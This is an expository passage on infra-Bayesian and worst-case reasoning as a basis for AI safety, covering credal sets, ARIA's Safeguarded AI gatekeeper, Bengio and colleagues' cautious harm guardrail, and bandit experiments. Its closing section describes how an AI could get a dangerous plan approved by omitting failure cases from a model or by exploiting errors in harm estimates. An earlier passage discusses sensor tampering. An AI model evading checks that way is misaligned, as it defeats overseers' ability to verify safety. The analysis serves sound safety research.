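In a bandit problem, the learner's actions affect the situation it faces next only through nature's choices within the true model. Real environments have states that persist, and some contain *traps*, mistakes that the agent cannot undo. Suppose one of two doors locks behind you forever, and your two models disagree about which. Whatever you do first, your average regret will fail to shrink to zero under at least one of the models. A theory of learning has to exclude traps or assume some way back. In Appel and Kosoy's reinforcement learning result, there is a way back because each episode returns the learner to the start.

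Their result also counts states one by one, so it is of little use in the astronomically large worlds that made realizability implausible. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a series of introductory posts, describes a more promising approach, which merges many detailed states into one coarse state and uses a credal set for the transitions between coarse states. An agent can then ignore the details and still have a guarantee about the full process. For example, a robot could treat "someone is in the corridor" as one state, without modelling where that person will walk. The guarantee is useful only if the coarse model is true and fairly narrow, and the regret bounds do not supply such a model.

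Computation remains a problem even in small worlds. Appel and Kosoy leave open whether any polynomial-time algorithm can achieve √T regret in tabular robust reinforcement learning. Such an algorithm exists when the learner can see its opponent's move, but the learner usually can't see nature's choice of distribution. Kosoy and Pathak suggest extending their techniques to this setting, and ask which other classes of robust model have enough structure to make both planning and learning efficient.

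## Does worst-case reasoning make AI agents safer?

A lower expectation is a guarantee if the truth lies in the credal set. Write p* for the true distribution and C for the set. If C contains p*, then for every option f

E_p*(f) ≥ min over p in C of E_p(f),

because p* is one of the distributions over which the minimum runs. Upper probabilities give a matching guarantee about harm. If every distribution in the set gives a proposed action at most a 1% chance of injuring someone, the true chance is at most 1%. An average over the set offers no such protection, since the true distribution may be worse than average.

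The argument is short, but its conditions are hard to meet. The set must contain the true distribution and still be narrow enough to give a useful guarantee. Researchers who want to build safe AI on this argument disagree about where such a set should come from.

### Sets that describe part of the world

The goal of Kosoy's research programme, the learning-theoretic agenda, is to develop AI systems that provably do what people want. On AXRP, Kosoy said that such a proof has to deal with the failure of realizability. Kosoy also called Bayesian agents dogmatic, because all their hypotheses are simple enough for them to compute and so they are certain that the world is that simple.

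A credal set can instead leave part of the world open, like the hypothesis that Bob plays heads in every even-numbered round of matching pennies. The agent gives each such hypothesis Cᵢ a prior weight wᵢ and values an option f at

Σ wᵢ · (min over p in Cᵢ of E_p(f)).

It is therefore Bayesian about which hypothesis to use and pessimistic within each one.

### Models that people can audit

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme in which people would help write the set of probability distributions. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, proposed a "gatekeeper" that lets an AI system operate only with a proof that it meets a safety specification. Experts and AI assistants first build a mathematical model of the system's surroundings, such as an electricity grid. The specification limits the probability of harm within that model. An AI then searches for a proof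 that the limit holds, and a much simpler program checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it.

Dalrymple wanted the models to express Knightian uncertainty as well as probability, because some spaces of possibilities have no probability measure, or even a standard way to spread probability evenly. One way to verify a plan would be to search for the worst case among the possibilities the model leaves open. If verification fails, a backup policy takes over. It does the task less well but is safe in more situations.

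The programme has since changed course. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), ARIA announced that it would stop investing in specialised AI systems because it expected ordinary frontier models to acquire most of the necessary skills soon. In the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann adds that an international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme moved £18 million from AI training to tools for writing and checking formal models, and its first applications are in cybersecurity. Ammann still wants the tools to handle imprecise probabilities, but only after deterministic and ordinary probabilistic models.

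### A cautious bound on harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) derive the set from a prior and data. They picture a committee whose members hold different theories of the world, one of which is true. If the members vote on whether an action is harmful, the one with the true theory may be outvoted. Following the member who predicts the most harm avoids this, but lets the least sensible member decide. The committee therefore keeps only the members whose theories are still plausible given the data, and follows the one among them who predicts the most harm.

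To do this, rank the theories by their posterior probability, and keep theory i if

P(i given the data) ≥ α · (total posterior probability of i and all theories ranked above it).

A *guardrail*, a program that approves or rejects another AI's actions, then rejects an action if any remaining theory gives harm a probability above some threshold. Suppose there are four theories:

| Posterior probability | Probability of harm | Kept if α is at most |
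|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 0.30 | 2% | 0.33 |
| 0.08 | 50% | 0.08 |
| 0.02 | 90% | 0.02 |

With α = 0.05, the fourth theory drops out and the bound on harm is 50%. With α = 0.1, only the first two theories remain and the bound is 2%. This is lower than the ordinary Bayesian average of 6.5%, so an agent whose set is too narrow can be less cautious than an ordinary Bayesian agent.

Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is below δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays in the set forever. This is because the reciprocal of its posterior probability never rises on average when the true theory generates the data, so the chance that the reciprocal ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. Unless that happens, the true theory's posterior probability stays above α, which is enough to pass the test because the total on the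 right is never more than 1.

The difficulty is that α has to be very small. With 1,024 equally likely theories and δ = 0.05, it must be below 0.00005, so a theory with about one chance in 20,000 of being true can rule out an action. A realistic list of theories would be far longer. The proof also assumes realizability, which Kosoy's theory is meant to avoid. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to handle theories that explain only part of the world.

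Keeping several theories protects against one danger that more data cannot remove. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when the system's sensors *record* harm. The two fit the data equally well until somebody tampers with the sensors, so until then a Bayesian average depends on their prior weights no matter how much data arrives. With a small enough α, both theories are likely to remain in the set. If the theory about real harm classifies tampering as harmful, the guardrail can then reject the first attempt to tamper.

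Later proposals keep the guardrail but apply caution in other ways. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a "Scientist AI" that estimates the probability that an action will cause harm. It would also reject questions whose premises are nearly impossible, because probabilities conditional on such premises are unreliable or undefined. LawZero, an organisation that Yoshua Bengio launched in 2025, trains its version only to predict, with no goals of its own. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, from November 2026, describes the system as still being built.

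In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), a guardrail withholds a prediction if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, log(p/(1 − p)), by at least a set threshold compared with withholding it. Doubling a small probability raises the log-odds by about 0.7, whether from 1% to 2% or from one in a million to two in a million. Developers allow for errors in the estimates by setting the threshold low. If doing nothing is dangerous, as with an autopilot, the system needs a conservative default action instead.

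### An infra-Bayesian program

Aryal and colleagues tested worst-case reasoning in a program that handles small problems without lasting states. When they gave it a single distribution, it made the same choices as a Bayesian program in four two-armed bandit problems.

The main experiment is a "trap bandit". One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world, there is nothing else to learn. In a risky world, the arm that gives the reward more often also has a small chance of losing the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has ordinary probabilities for which arm gives the reward more often, but Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is safe or risky. The Bayesian agents have a prior probability for a risky world. Some are greedy and always take the action with the highest expected reward. Others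 use *Thompson sampling*, which means they pick a hypothesis at random according to their beliefs and act as if it were true.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior for a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.650 | 609.6 | 960 |
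| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 0.075 | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.645 | 595.2 | 950.4 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0 | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.015 | 1.6 | 6.8 |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, and exactly as well as a greedy Bayesian with the correct prior. But in mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about a hundred times the greedy Bayesian's.

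The regrets imply about 100 rounds and a 1% chance of catastrophe each time the agent pulls the trapped arm. That arm gives rewards more often, so it is worth 0.4 more per round than the other arm in a safe world, but 9.6 less in a risky one. A greedy Bayesian should therefore avoid it whenever the probability of a risky world is above 4%. The failing agents started at 1% when the true probability was 99%. The experiment shows that worst-case reasoning protects against an extreme prior, but a Bayesian that started at 50% would also have avoided the trap.

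In a safe world, the infra-Bayesian agent's regret of 39.6 means it chose the worse arm in about 99 of 100 rounds. It could not discover that the world was safe, because it avoided the arm that would have shown this. If 1% of worlds are risky, the better-paying arm gains 0.3 per round on average, even after counting the catastrophes. Someone who still thinks choosing that arm is reckless may believe that a loss of 1,000 understates the harm. If the loss were 10,000, the Bayesian with the right prior would avoid the arm too.

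In Aryal and colleagues' other bandit, an unknown process resets the reward probabilities before every round, keeping the first arm's between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second arm's between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always picks the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4 per round. If the probabilities are 0.7 for the first arm and 0.4 for the second, it averages 0.3 less per round than it would with the first arm. An agent that always picks the first arm can average 0.5 less than it would with the second, when the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.8. But Aryal and colleagues gave each of their Bayesian agents a prior concentrated on a single corner of the range, and acknowledge that an agent with a uniform prior would also pick the second arm.

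The infra-Bayesian agent never switches, however often the first arm gives a higher reward. Aryal and colleagues defend this as correct because an adversary could make the first arm look attractive and then lower its reward. That is a good reason to stay if the agent wants the guarantee in every round, but it can do better over many rounds. If the adversary cannot predict the agent's random choices, an algorithm such as Exp3 earns nearly as much as always choosing the better arm. Its long-run average is therefore also at least about 0.4, and would rise towards 0.7 if the first arm kept giving that reward.

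In Newcomb's problem, where the program knew the predictor's accuracy and had nothing to learn, it took one box whenever that was the better policy.

Aryal and colleagues note that the program's regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and that nobody has yet scaled the method to large hypothesis classes or continuous states.

### Does every action look catastrophic?

In these bandits, the experimenters chose a small set of distributions that contained the true one. The main objection to worst-case reasoning is that an agent in the open world would need a much wider set, which for almost any action will contain a distribution under which the action ends in disaster. Every lower expectation is then close to the worst possible value, so a maximin agent can only choose the option that looks least catastrophic, and a guardrail would reject everything. Maximality instead permits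 nearly everything, because hardly any option is better than another under every distribution in the set.

Bengio and colleagues saw this happen with only 1,024 theories. Their test used a bandit with ten arms, each with ten known yes-or-no features. An unknown selection of the features determined the average rewards, and each possible selection was a theory. If a reward exceeded a limit, the bandit exploded and the game ended, which imitates a conflict between profit and safety. They ran 10,000 games of up to 25 rounds with each guardrail.

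When α was close to 0, as the theorem requires, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. When α was close to 1, it rarely rejected anything, so explosions were frequent. At middling values, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the ordinary Bayesian average. The test also made inaction harmless, because the game ended if the guardrail rejected every action.

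Defenders of infra-Bayesianism reply that a hypothesis doesn't affect the decision if its worst case is equally bad whatever the agent does. Suppose an agent can play a slot machine or phone its family. It gives 95% weight to an ordinary day and 5% to the hypothesis that anything could happen, including a meteor that kills everyone. If both actions are worth 0 in the worst case under the second hypothesis, that hypothesis adds the same amount to the value of each action, and the agent chooses as if the day were ordinary.

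Critics answer that some choices still matter a little. A last call to one's family has some value even if a meteor is coming, so an agent that plans for the worst might spend its life saying goodbye. Giving the call a value of 0.01 in that case shows when this happens:

| | Ordinary day | Anything could happen | Weighted 95 to 5 | One merged set, no weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play | 0.5 | 0 | 0.475 | 0 |
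| Phone | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.3805 | 0.01 |

The agent phones if it uses no weights, but plays if it does, because the small difference under the meteor hypothesis then counts for very little. Even if the call were worth 0, both actions would have a value of 0 under the merged set and the agent would be indifferent, so the meteor hypothesis stops affecting the choice only if the agent gives it a weight.

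The defence therefore relies on a probability for the hypothesis that anything could happen, and an agent under Knightian uncertainty has no grounds for such a number. A rough guess is enough in this example, because the agent plays whenever that probability is below about 91%. A rough guess is less adequate in the trap bandit, where the agent's own choice can cause the disaster and a weight of 4% on the risky world is enough to change the decision. Such hypotheses matter most for safety, and they still affect what the agent chooses.

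A guardrail needs a different correction because it compares the probability of harm with a fixed threshold. If one theory in its set predicts disaster whatever anyone does, the guardrail will reject every action. Measuring harm relative to doing nothing solves this. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* makes this comparison with log-odds, and Dalrymple suggests a specification that counts only harm that would not have occurred if the AI had done nothing. With either method, the guardrail will still reject an action if one theory in its set predicts that the action would be disastrous and inaction would be safe.

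The direct remedy is to narrow the set. Dalrymple looks for applications that scientists already understand in principle, where they can take the necessary measurements and small errors do not ruin the forecast. Balancing an electricity grid may qualify, and engineers could justifiably exclude most disasters from a model of it. The method is little help for a general-purpose assistant, whose actions could affect almost anything.

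Another remedy is to learn the constraints, as Kosoy's agents do. They begin with many partial descriptions of the world and come to rely on those that the evidence supports. But an agent may be able to learn that an action is dangerous only by trying it, as in the trap bandit. Bengio and colleagues suggest having a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour, so that the agent can learn which actions are safe without testing the others. This could limit the agent to actions much like the mentor's. A constraint that has held so far may also fail later.

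### Who chooses the set?

A proof that an action is safe under every distribution in a set cannot show that the set contains the true distribution. Someone has to judge that, and developers often have a reason to prefer a narrow set, because it lets the system do more. Under the cautious harm bound, they choose the prior, α and the acceptable probability of harm. A developer who raises α after the guardrail blocks a profitable action may lose the guarantee without any visible change in how the system works.

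Dalrymple has teams of experts audit the model of the world, while the groups that a system would affect deliberate about which risks are acceptable and whether to deploy it. This separates the facts from attitudes towards them, as Gajdos and colleagues did with separate parts of a formula. Experts may still build their own caution into the model, but because it is written down, others can at least see and dispute its assumptions.

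Ammann expects audits to matter more as AI takes over the search for proofs, because people will then mainly have to trust the specifications and assumptions. The programme is therefore funding tools that look for hidden assumptions and show auditors cases they may have missed. Another of its research questions is how to combine affected people's views of acceptable risk when those views conflict or are only partly known.

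AI systems would also help write the models, and Ammann treats how far people can rely on them as an open question. Bengio and colleagues worry that an agent could learn to propose actions that exploit errors in the harm estimate. An auditor can examine each assumption a model states, but a missing possibility is harder to notice. An AI could get a dangerous plan approved just by leaving out the distributions under which the plan fails, and the proof checker would find nothing wrong. Both versions of the programme's plan include monitors that compare incoming data with the model while a system runs. These can reveal an omission once events depart from the model, which is early enough only if the harm is slow or reversible.
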